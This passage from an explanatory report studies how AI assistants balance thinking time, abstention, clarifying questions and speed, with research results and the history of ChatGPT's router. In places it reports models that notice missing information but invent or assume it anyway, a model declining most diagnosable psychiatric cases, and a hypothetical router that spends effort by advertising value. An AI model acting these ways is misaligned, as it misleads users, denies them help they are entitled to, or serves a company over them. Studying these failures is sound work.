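| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy barely fell. On the other tests, ordinary training left the model worse calibrated than before, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The Brier term halved the original calibration error on those tests, but the remaining gap of 21 points is still too large for a tenant who needs to be 95% sure.

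### Does learning to reason discourage abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram. Abstaining was defined broadly, and included asking for clarification or pointing out what was missing. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

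Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had made them more accurate. Raising one model's thinking budget from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens further improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and sometimes included invented information that was missing from the question.

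Two pairs of models from early 2025 are weak evidence for a general claim, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found a likely cause. They tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, at different stages of training, and abstention fell after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training resembles a benchmark with a threshold of zero, because a model can earn a reward by guessing but not by saying "I don't know".

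*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered. They typically detected within the first quarter of their reasoning that information was missing, but carried on, for instance by assuming a typical number. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones.

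To correct this, Tsvilodub and colleagues subtracted part of the reward for reasoning that continued after the model had identified the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right) − 0.5 × share of the reasoning after that point

A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 of its reasoning receives a reward of 0.63 if it correctly abstains after sentence 40, and 0.92 if it does so after sentence 12. Training with this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made reasoning 44% shorter, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. An ordinary length penalty lowered accuracy by nine points and left the models less responsive to the stakes. When told that the task was very important, models trained with the new reward added 134 tokens of reasoning on answerable questions, compared with 91 for those trained with the length penalty.

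Other results show that thinking doesn't always reduce abstention. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In one video of each pair the outcome was clear, and in the other a small change, such as a wall in front of a collision, made it impossible to determine. The table shows how often models abstained when they should have, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

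| Model | Ordinary prompt, no thinking | Ordinary prompt, thinking | Explicit instruction, no thinking | Explicit instruction, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 49% | 63% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL | 38% | 29% | 66% | 74% |

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect of thinking on abstention depends on how a model learned to reason. It also depends on the prompt, since thinking made Qwen3-VL abstain less under the ordinary prompt but more when the prompt allowed it to abstain. For both models, this instruction made more difference than thinking did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a suitable system prompt increased abstention.

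More effort doesn't reliably make models abstain when they should. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT-5.4 planned tasks for a robot and abstained less often from impossible or ambiguous ones at higher effort settings. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases, some of which lacked enough information for a diagnosis. The model diagnosed 24.2% of these incomplete cases anyway with thinking off, 18.9% with a thinking budget of 128 tokens and 23.2% with 2,048. It also declined to diagnose about 71% of the cases that did contain enough information, so it had trouble telling the two kinds of case apart.

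### Asking the user

Asking the user a question is worthwhile if the reply is likely to improve the outcome enough to justify the trouble. *CATWAY* (2026) proves a version of this rule for a robot that can act on an instruction, refuse it or ask about it. Suppose the assistant in the worked case is only 60% sure because it can't tell whether the landlord agreed to a shorter notice period. Rereading the lease won't settle that. If the tenant's reply would raise its confidence to 95%, asking is worth 0.80 points, minus the trouble of replying.

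Ambiguous wording alone doesn't justify a clarifying question. The prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tell a model to answer an ambiguous question unless it can reliably give a different answer under another reading. If it can't answer reliably under any reading, it should abstain.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on 1,832 real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, "the female singer on 'Gimme Shelter'" could mean Merry Clayton, who sang on the record, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. Giving the models an already clarified question raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. The smaller model mostly lacked the facts, so asking the user to clarify would usually have wasted their time.

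By default, models rarely asked for clarification or abstained. Baan and colleagues had each model write ten answers and then read them before choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. The model was supposed to ask if the answers addressed different readings of the question, and to abstain if they contradicted each other on the facts. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 40.1% to as much as 63.8%, mainly because it abstained on many it would have got wrong. Gemini reached 69.8%, but just telling it about the three options had already brought it to 67.4%. Models still had trouble distinguishing when to ask from when to abstain. Gemini also simulated the users, so the results don't show whether real users would tire of the questions.

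### Handing the question to a person

*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) studied systems that pass difficult questions to a human expert, using 500 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. In the simpler system, a reasoning model hands over a problem if its reasoning runs unusually long, because long reasoning is often less accurate. Handing over 7.5% of the problems cut a large Qwen3 model's error rate from 2.8% to below 1% on the rest, or from 14 errors to four or fewer. Handing over 20% cut DeepSeek R1's error rate from about 6% to 3%. The method didn't help OpenAI's o3, whose long answers were nearly as accurate as its short ones.

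Using the reasoning model first makes every user wait, so the second system starts with a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, which estimates the probability that its own answer is right. It answers if the probability is above an upper threshold, sends the problem straight to the expert if it is below a lower threshold ("failing fast"), and calls the reasoning model if it is in between.

If the fast model handles half the problems, the average wait should be the fast model's time plus half the reasoning model's. The table compares the saving calculated this way with the saving Zellinger and Thomson measured.

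| Reasoning model | Average wait on its own | Expected saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 125.9 s | 40% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.7 s | 36% | 26% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.6 s | 32% | 13% |

The calculation is wrong because it uses the reasoning model's average time per problem for the problems that remain. The fast model keeps the easy problems, which the reasoning model would have solved quickly, and sends it the harder ones. DeepSeek R1 must have spent about 108 seconds on each problem it received, instead of 90. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Sending the hardest problems to the expert only partly offsets it. Adaptive thinking has the same limitation, because an assistant that skips thinking on the easier half of its requests saves less than half of its thinking time.

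The faster system also made more mistakes. Qwen3's accuracy, averaged over hand-over rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 99% to 96%, so errors became roughly four times as common.

In *ThinkJev* (2026), a model choosing between listed options first checks how much probability it gives each one. If it is confident enough, it answers at once. Otherwise, the same model thinks first, without having to process the request again. The operator sets the confidence threshold to meet a target error rate. On new decisions, every Qwen3.5 model tested stayed within the target whenever that target allowed it any fast answers.

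Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert is always right and replies instantly. If an expert took ten minutes per problem, sending them 7.5% of the problems would add 45 seconds to the average wait, more than the fast model saved. Experts probably also make more mistakes on the problems that a model can't solve. Some users can't wait for an expert at all, such as a tenant who has five minutes to post a notice and whose lawyer won't reply until the next morning.

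## What users want from speed and how an assistant could infer it

To choose between thinking for a minute and replying quickly, an assistant needs some idea of how much the delay matters to the user, and users seldom say. Experiments show how people react to waiting, but they also show that people judge an answer partly by how it arrives, so what users seem to like is an unreliable guide to what helps them.

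### How a wait changes people's opinion of an answer

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person completed three short tasks with an assistant's help. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to change careers. The assistant's answers began 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each request, depending on the person's group, and then appeared at a steady 25 tokens per second.

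All the answers came from GPT-4o, and the longer waits involved no extra reasoning. The software held the text back while a cursor pulsed on the screen. Participants then rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Result | 2-second wait | 9-second wait | 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Participants who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |

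People rated answers as less thoughtful after a 2-second delay than after 9 or 20 seconds. They also rated answers as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), but the usefulness rating after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The delay had no reliable effect on people's trust, their frustration or how many requests they sent.

People found answers to creative tasks clearer and more useful than answers to advice tasks, and they sent more requests when doing creative tasks (6.2 on average, compared with 5.1). But Tan and colleagues found no reliable sign that the delay affected ratings more for one kind of task than for the other.

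They also asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% said it had little or no effect, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% found the wait frustrating or disruptive.

The effects on ratings are small, about a third of a point or less on a scale where most answers already scored around 6. Participants had no deadline and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show how long a tenant with a notice to post would wait.

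### Why it matters that waiting alone has an effect

Ratings for thoughtfulness rose even though the assistant had done no more thinking. A company that lets its model reason for longer and then sees better ratings could mistake the effect of the wait for an improvement in the answers. The company could separate the two by also testing an assistant that waits just as long without reasoning.

The effect also gives companies a reason to add pauses. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might pace responses even when the model could reply faster. They also warn that staged pauses can lead users to credit the AI with reasoning it hasn't done, and they recommend explaining the pauses or letting users control them. For a tenant whose time is worth a cent a second, a pause that extends the wait from 2 seconds to 9 costs 7 cents and makes the date no more likely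 to be right.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, the site began to reuse stored answers to some repeated questions, choosing at random when to do so. A fresh answer took a median of 4.3 seconds to appear in full, while a stored one took 0.3 seconds.

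For 265 texts, visitors had picked a winner both when the text was fresh and when it was a replay. These texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. Many of the repeated questions were simple, such as the capital of France, but the instant version's disadvantage was larger for long answers than for short ones.

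The evidence doesn't show that people like to wait. Chen and colleagues also looked at 324,029 conversations where both answers appeared gradually, some of them slowed by busy servers. Slower answers didn't win more votes. When the wait doubled, the results were compatible with anything from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4.

Slower answers made visitors less likely to ask another question. About 23% normally asked one, and doubling the wait lowered that share by around 1.3 percentage points. Most of the loss came from very long waits. The share hardly differed among groups of conversations with median waits between 10 and 40 seconds. Compared with the fastest group, it was 0.9 points lower at a median wait of 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower at 111 seconds. In 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, people were also less likely to continue when congestion had slowed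 a reply.

These findings are consistent if people think a very fast answer is careless, but don't think better of an answer for taking even longer, and some eventually give up waiting. Earlier research supports the first part. In experiments by Buell and Norton that Chen and colleagues describe, people valued a simulated travel site more when it showed its search in progress. The number of sites it searched made no difference. Other researchers found that people trust slow predictions from algorithms less, apparently because they think prediction should be easy for a machine. A 40-second pause before an easy answer like "Paris" might look like a fault for the same reason.

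None of this shows how much users mind waiting. Votes and ratings measure how good an answer seems, and a visitor who asks no second question may have left annoyed or found what they needed. The averages also combine users who were in a hurry with users who had plenty of time.

### Clues to an unstated preference

An assistant therefore has to look for signs of what this user wants. The table lists six kinds of signs, with examples from the lease question and similar requests.

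| Clue | Example | What it may suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Quick question" | The user wants a fast answer | The user may only mean that the question seems simple |
| Kind of task | Brainstorming names, or reading a contract | Speed for the names, accuracy for the contract | A date in a lease can look like a simple lookup |
| Deadline | "The post goes in five minutes" | Waiting is expensive | Most deadlines leave time for a minute's thought |
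| Consequences of an error | "I'm about to give notice" | The stakes are high | Users who don't see the danger won't mention it |
| Past behaviour | The user often cuts the thinking short | The user prefers speed | The earlier requests may have been trivial |
| Corrections | "You should have read page five" | The user wants more care | Users correct only the mistakes they notice |

The same words can be evidence about both urgency and stakes. A tenant who writes "I'm sending the notice tonight" sounds hurried but still has several hours, so a 40-second wait matters little. The message also shows that a wrong date could be expensive. An assistant that treated every mention of a deadline as a request for speed would spend too little time checking this tenant's date.

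The kind of task can mislead an assistant in a similar way. The French AI company Mistral offers a fast mode, and its *Flash Answers* recommends that mode for brainstorming, first drafts and quick factual questions, such as checking a date during a meeting, and a slower mode for problems with several logical steps. The tenant's question looks like checking a date, but the minimum term means that answering it takes several steps.

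What people say they want may not help much. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them write. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Participants made 750 choices in total, then ranked the four factors by importance.

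On average, people ranked urgency first among the factors, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. The effort of writing an email had a correlation of 0.6 with how strongly people preferred help with it. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, one with equal weights predicted 58.9%, and one with weights based on behaviour predicted 61.3%.

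This result is weaker than it first looks. Urgency and effort had almost the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), and the correlations rest on just 16 emails. The rule using behavioural weights was wrong nearly two times in five, even though the weights came from the participants' own choices, which probably inflated its accuracy. The choices were also about help with drafting, not how long an assistant should think. Still, Lai and colleagues give a reason to check what people say about urgency against what they do.

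### Do models respond to these clues?

There is little direct evidence on whether a hint of hurry changes how long a model thinks, and none of the experiments described so far compared the same question with and without one. The closest result is from Tsvilodub and colleagues, whose models reasoned for longer when told that a task was very important, though the extra reasoning would take only two or three seconds at 50 tokens per second. That result depended on an explicit statement about stakes, which the tenant who mentions a notice in passing has not made.

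Researchers could adapt the design of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). It gives models a preference, either as a plain summary or as raw material they must infer it from, in the user's message or in a tool result. It then measures how often the answer follows the preference, and how often it does so without the written reasoning mentioning that decision. The second measure matters here because a model might shorten its work after reading "quick question" and leave no record of why.

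A shorter response to a hurried user also isn't necessarily more efficient. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) points out that comparing final accuracy with total reasoning length can't show whether an instruction improves the answer at a given length or only makes the model stop sooner. If "quickly" only makes it stop sooner, the hurried tenant gets the same half-finished calculation as someone who interrupts the model.

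### Working out whether the user is in a hurry

An assistant can use the decision rule for thinking longer even when it is unsure how much a user's time is worth. Suppose thinking for 40 seconds lowers the chance of an error by 15 percentage points, and an error costs $8. Thinking is then worth 0.15 × $8 = $1.20.

The assistant doesn't know whether the user is patient and values a second at 1 cent, or hurried and values it at 5 cents. The wait costs a patient user $0.40 and a hurried one $2.00, so thinking leaves the patient user 80 cents better off and the hurried user 80 cents worse off. If *h* is the chance that the user is in a hurry, then:

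expected cost of waiting = $0.40 × (1 − h) + $2.00 × h = $0.40 + $1.60 × h

This is less than $1.20 when *h* is below 50%. If 30% of users are in a hurry and the assistant knows nothing else, the expected cost is 88 cents, so it should think.

Now the user begins with "quick question". Suppose 60% of hurried users type that phrase, and 15% of patient ones do. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

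chance of hurry = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 ÷ 0.285 = 63%

The expected cost of waiting rises to $1.41, so a fast answer is now better by 21 cents. But the phrase doesn't justify a fast answer to every question. If an error costs $10, thinking is worth $1.50, and a fast answer is better only if the chance that the user is in a hurry is above 69%, up from 50%. That chance is still 63%, so the assistant should think.

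| Cost of an error | Value of thinking | Think if the chance of hurry is | Best choice after "quick question" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.15 | never low enough | answer at once |
| $8 | $1.20 | below 50% | answer at once |
| $10 | $1.50 | below 69% | think |
| $3,000 | $450 | anything | think |

With these figures, the user's hurry affects the decision only if an error costs between $2.67 and $13.33. Below that range the assistant should answer quickly even if the user is patient, and above it the assistant should think longer even if the user is in a hurry. For the lease question, it is therefore far more important to find out whether the tenant is about to give notice than whether they are impatient.

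If an error costs $8, an assistant that always thinks leaves users 32 cents better off on average than one that always answers fast. Thinking unless the user writes "quick question" raises that gain to 38 cents, and always knowing who was in a hurry would raise it to 56 cents. So even a phrase that is four times as common among hurried users provides only a quarter of the possible improvement over always thinking.

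Further clues can raise or lower the estimate. Before the user types anything, the odds that they are in a hurry are 3 to 7. The phrase multiplies those odds by four, to 12 to 7. If the user has also pasted in six pages of lease, and patient users do that twice as often as hurried ones, the odds fall to 6 to 7, a 46% chance of hurry, and thinking is the better choice again at $8. Multiplying like this works only if each clue adds independent information. "Quick question" and "ASAP" in the same message largely repeat each other, so an assistant that multiplied by four for each would be too sure that the user is in a hurry.

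The figures of 60% and 15% are invented. A developer could try to estimate real ones by comparing the wording of requests with what users did next, such as whether they waited or cut the thinking short. This would follow Lai and colleagues' advice to learn from behaviour, but it would miss anyone who didn't notice the button or had already left.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives general guidance on inferring what a user wants. It tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, using context, background knowledge and the user's history where available.

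It also ranks instructions by authority and distinguishes two kinds of default for dealing with users. An explicit instruction can override either kind, but context or user history can also override the weaker kind, called a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. If a preference for careful answers were a guideline, a user who says "the post goes in five minutes" could override it in the same way.

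When a request is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should generally assume that the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person and avoid trivial questions. The same assumption is a sound starting point for estimating how much a user values time. In the worked example, 30% of users value a second at 5 cents and the rest at 1 cent, so the average is 2.2 cents. Using that average leads to the best decision until the assistant has a clue about the particular user.

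Under OpenAI's rules, an agent acting on a user's behalf should ask how to balance side effects, cost, speed and quality if the user's preference is unclear and asking is practical. If asking isn't practical, the agent should make assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible situation and avoid significant risks the user hasn't approved. This favours thinking longer about the lease question, since some people who ask it have a lot at stake. OpenAI also counts generating tokens as a possible side effect, because it uses the user's time and money.

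A company could present its own interests as a guess about what the user wants. The *Model Spec* therefore forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, which OpenAI described in March 2026 as a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit. That should rule out a model that assumes users are in a hurry in order to save OpenAI money. But the *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

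These passages come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models and clarity about what a model can do.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goal behind it and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. Here, those standards would include giving the date before the last post and taking the minimum term into account. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

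Principles like these direct a model to take a deadline into account, but they don't specify how much accuracy it should give up to save 40 seconds.

### Guessing, asking and remembering

Asking the user would settle the matter, but it takes time. After "quick question" in the $8 case, the assistant's best guess is to answer at once. There is a 37% chance that this guess is wrong and that more thought would have gained the user 80 cents, so knowing for certain is worth 29 cents. At that point a second of the user's time costs 3.5 cents on average, so asking "Do you need this right away?" is worthwhile only if the user can read and answer it in about eight seconds. A single tap might be quick enough, but a typed reply probably wouldn't be.

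Typing may tire users as well as take time. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), which compared ways of searching for live events, attributes users' fatigue with chat to both the effort of composing queries and waiting for the AI. Frequent questions can also become ineffective. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may teach them to approve everything automatically.

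A question about timing is more useful when the reply also improves the answer. If a tenant asks when they can leave, the assistant could ask, "When do you plan to send the notice?" The reply helps it judge the stakes and the time available, and it needs the date anyway to work out when the tenant can leave. It would learn less by asking, "How long should I think?", and the tenant may have no idea.

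An assistant that remembers a user's preferences can ask about speed once and apply the answer to many requests. If a user once says "take your time with anything legal", the assistant can think longer about a later question on a lease without asking again. Memory works best for preferences that stay much the same, such as a dislike of long waits during casual conversation, and works badly for stakes, which can change from one request to the next. A tenant who asks about a lease out of curiosity in March may be about to give notice in April, when a stored preference for fast answers would do harm.

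Learning from users' behaviour also biases an assistant towards speed, because users notice a slow answer more easily than a wrong one. OpenAI faced the same problem when it shortened ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. An assistant that adjusts to each person's reactions could gradually stop checking leases for someone who has never been harmed by a wrong date.

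For most requests, an assistant can therefore reasonably guess how quickly the user wants an answer, as long as strong evidence of high stakes overrides any sign of hurry. Remembering the user's preferences can improve the initial guess if they are stored by type of task and the user can see and change them. Asking is worth the interruption when the user's reply could change both the answer and how much thought it needs.

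### Thinking before the user writes

An assistant can avoid part of the conflict by using time when nobody is waiting. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, developed a method they call proactive thinking, in which a model reasons while the user is reading its last message and typing the next one. It works without further training, in four steps:

- After sending a message, the model predicts several replies the user might give.
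- For each prediction, it starts to write the reasoning and the response it would give.
- When the real reply arrives, software selects the prediction most similar to it.
- The model checks the prepared text against the real reply, keeps the part that still fits and continues from there.

The check goes through the prepared text token by token and keeps each one with this probability:

chance of keeping a token = min(1, ℓ × probability given the real reply ÷ probability given the predicted reply)

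The constant ℓ is at least 1, and a higher value keeps more of the prepared text but may lower quality. Suppose the assistant has asked when the tenant moved in and has prepared a response to the predicted answer, "last January". If the user instead says "two years ago", a token that was 80% likely under the prediction may now be only 8% likely. With ℓ at 1, the model keeps that token one time in ten. When it first rejects a token, it discards the rest of the prepared text and starts reasoning again.

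Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on three tasks. In 20 Questions, the model had to guess an object by asking yes-or-no questions. In AgentClinic, it had to diagnose patients by questioning them, and in IN3 it had to find out what a user meant by a vague request. They assumed the model generates 100 tokens per second and people type about one. The table shows the accuracy and average wait per turn for Qwen3.6-27B.

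| Task | No thinking | Thinking after the reply | Thinking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 78.3%, 0.15 s | 81.1%, 2.15 s | 82.7%, 1.03 s |
| AgentClinic | 35.5%, 0.22 s | 46.7%, 2.56 s | 47.4%, 1.43 s |
| IN3 | 76.4%, 0.25 s | 83.0%, 3.04 s | 83.7%, 2.32 s |

Thinking ahead cut the wait by 52% in 20 Questions, 44% in AgentClinic and 24% in IN3, without lowering accuracy. The saving shrinks from one task to the next because the replies get harder to predict. A player can answer only yes or no, a patient can describe symptoms in many ways, and a person with a vague request can say almost anything. Results for other models were similar, although a larger Qwen model lost about two points of accuracy in 20 Questions.

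These waits lasted only a few seconds, and real people may be less predictable than simulated ones. The method also uses extra computation, since the model prepares several responses and uses at most one. It can't help with an opening message that contains both the lease and the question, because the assistant had nothing to read beforehand. But if the tenant uploads the lease and then spends 20 seconds typing, an assistant could use that time to find the clauses about notice and minimum terms.

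### Replying now and correcting later

The assistant can also answer at once and keep thinking in the background. Mistral recommends a manual version of this for writing: get a fast first draft, then switch to the standard model to polish it. Drafts suit this approach because nobody has to act on them right away.

A correction to a factual answer is worth nothing if the user has already acted on the answer or closed the app. In the $8 case, 40 seconds of background thinking is worth $1.20 to a hurried user who hasn't yet acted on the first answer. If half of such users have already acted, the average benefit falls to 60 cents. Reading the follow-up for five seconds costs 25 cents, which leaves a gain of 35 cents before the price of the tokens. The assistant should therefore mention what it hasn't checked, so that the user knows it may be worth waiting.

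An assistant can also reply early by showing what it plans to do. OpenAI introduced a version of this in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can present a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. For example, a tenant who reads that the assistant will look up the notice clause could add that the landlord agreed to a shorter period. Showing the plan doesn't make the answer arrive sooner, but it can keep the assistant from spending a minute on the wrong question.

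### A button to stop thinking

With a stop button, the assistant can start thinking and let users who are in a hurry interrupt it. Suppose that in the $8 case every hurried user presses the button after three seconds, loses 15 cents by waiting, and then gets a fast answer. Patient users wait and gain 80 cents. If 30% of users are in a hurry, the average gain over always answering at once is 51.5 cents, compared with 38 cents from guessing by the phrase "quick question" and 56 cents from knowing exactly who is in a hurry.

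The button also changes what the assistant should do after seeing the phrase. The user is then 63% likely to be in a hurry, and without the button a fast answer is best. With the button, the assistant does better to start thinking, which gains an average of 20 cents because patient users gain more by waiting than hurried users lose in three seconds.

This calculation assumes that people notice the button and press it promptly, and only when speed matters more to them than accuracy. It also assumes that the answer they get is as good as the fast answer they would otherwise have had, which depends on what happens to the interrupted work. Google tested a "Skip" button in its Gemini app that, according to Android Authority, stopped the thinking and switched to a smaller Flash model. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* describes its successor, "Answer now", as giving a faster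 answer without switching models, but Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google's Josh Woodward as saying that the answer comes from the 3 Flash model.

Whether the same model or a different one answers matters most to someone who has already waited. The same model can use whatever it has worked out so far, as Qwen3 does when software interrupts its reasoning. A tenant who presses the button after 30 seconds might then get a date that accounts for the minimum term. If a different model starts again without that reasoning, the tenant has waited 30 seconds and still gets the date from the notice clause.

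## What happened when products made the choice

OpenAI and Anthropic each changed how a popular product sets its thinking time, then reversed the change. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router in August 2025 and withdrew it from free users four months later. Anthropic lowered the default effort level of Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026 and raised it again after 34 days. Both companies made other changes in the same weeks, so working out what users were reacting to takes some care.

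### ChatGPT's router

With GPT-5, ChatGPT began using a router to choose between a fast model, which answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which handled the harder ones. The router replaced a menu of models that Altman had called a "very confusing mess", as Goldman reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

*GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* (Doug, Patel and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of how GPT-5's router worked. Its choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

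Of these signals, only correctness would reliably count against the router when a tenant gets a quick, plausible but wrong date. The tenant has no reason to switch models and may prefer the shorter answer. But OpenAI can measure correctness only when it has a right answer to compare with, and it has few for questions about leases. Preferences are also hard to interpret, because people judge an answer partly by how long it took to arrive.

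The share of people using reasoning models rose about sevenfold among free users, to 7%, and more than threefold among Plus subscribers, to 24%. Doug and colleagues report increases of about that size on the first day. These figures count people, not requests, so someone who used the reasoning model once counts the same as someone who used it all day. Curiosity about a new product may also explain some of the rise, especially among subscribers, who could select the reasoning model themselves.

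The router used reasoning for many people who would never have picked it from a menu, but the figures don't show whether those people's questions needed it, or whether fast answers were the right choice for the other 93% of free users.

### Complaints at the launch

Users began to complain within days, though several of the complaints Goldman describes had little to do with how long the assistant thought. OpenAI had removed older models that some people relied on as therapists, friends or romantic partners. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought the main problem was that GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

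Other complaints did concern the router. Many users disliked what they saw as a loss of control, and developers reported worse performance. OpenAI said it had fixed "buggy routing", so the first few days are poor evidence of how people would react to a router that worked as intended. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected but couldn't confirm that the router sometimes split a query between models and combined answers that contradicted each other.

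Some users also suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. The suspicion was easy to believe because OpenAI had sharply reduced the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make. ChatGPT also switched users to smaller versions of the models once they reached a limit. Someone who got a poor answer therefore couldn't tell whether the router had misclassified the question, a bug had misdirected it, or they had reached a limit.

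OpenAI responded by adding three modes, called Auto, Fast and Thinking. It also let users see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, brought back GPT-4o for paying users, and temporarily raised the limit on Thinking to 3,000 messages a week. Altman still expected most people to stay on Auto. Because OpenAI made these changes at almost the same time, nobody can tell how much letting users choose a mode did to satisfy them.

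### Why free users lost the router

In November 2025, OpenAI began letting GPT-5.1 Instant decide when to do some light reasoning on tougher questions, while Auto still chose between Instant and Thinking, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

On 11 December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose Thinking from a menu. If Instant could still reason lightly, these users kept some automatic reasoning. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

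OpenAI cited choice as its reason, but the change only removed an option, since free users could already select Thinking manually. The company also told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat. An unnamed source cited by The Decoder said instead that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes.

That account is plausible, since visitors to the French comparison website also asked fewer follow-up questions after very long waits. But the source gave no figure, and a small effect could have been enough to worry OpenAI, even if most people who waited for an answer kept coming back. For example, if 7% of free users still got answers from the reasoning model in December and one in ten of them stopped coming back, OpenAI would have lost only 0.7% of its more than 700 million free users, but that is about five million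 people.

Cost is another possible reason, because free users pay no subscription fees to help cover the computing that reasoning uses. OpenAI's decision to keep the router for Plus and Pro fits either explanation, since subscribers help pay for the computing but may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved.

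Doug and colleagues had expected the router to help OpenAI make money from free users. A router that recognizes hard questions could also learn to recognize lucrative ones. It might give the cheapest answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and spend $50 of computing on finding a lawyer for a drunk-driving case, where a referral could earn a fee. It would spend little on a tenant's question about a lease, because the answer may be worth $3,000 to the tenant but nothing to an advertiser.

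Events so far haven't confirmed this. OpenAI began testing ads for free and Go users in February 2026, two months after it removed the router for them. The company says ChatGPT generates its answers independently of advertising.

### Conversations about distress

The router also handled one kind of request according to its stakes. In September 2025, it was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations as well as the reasoning models did, and that the router would send them to Instant so that people got help sooner.

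The delay itself may harm a person in distress, so the change makes sense if the two models really did perform equally well, as OpenAI itself judged.

Free users probably lost less protection when the router was withdrawn in December than The Decoder suggests. It describes the withdrawal as also removing a safety feature, but by then the router had been sending these conversations to the fast model for two months.

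### How ChatGPT sets its thinking now

Since the withdrawal, OpenAI has moved more of the choice to the user.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | What sets the amount of thinking |
|---|---|---|
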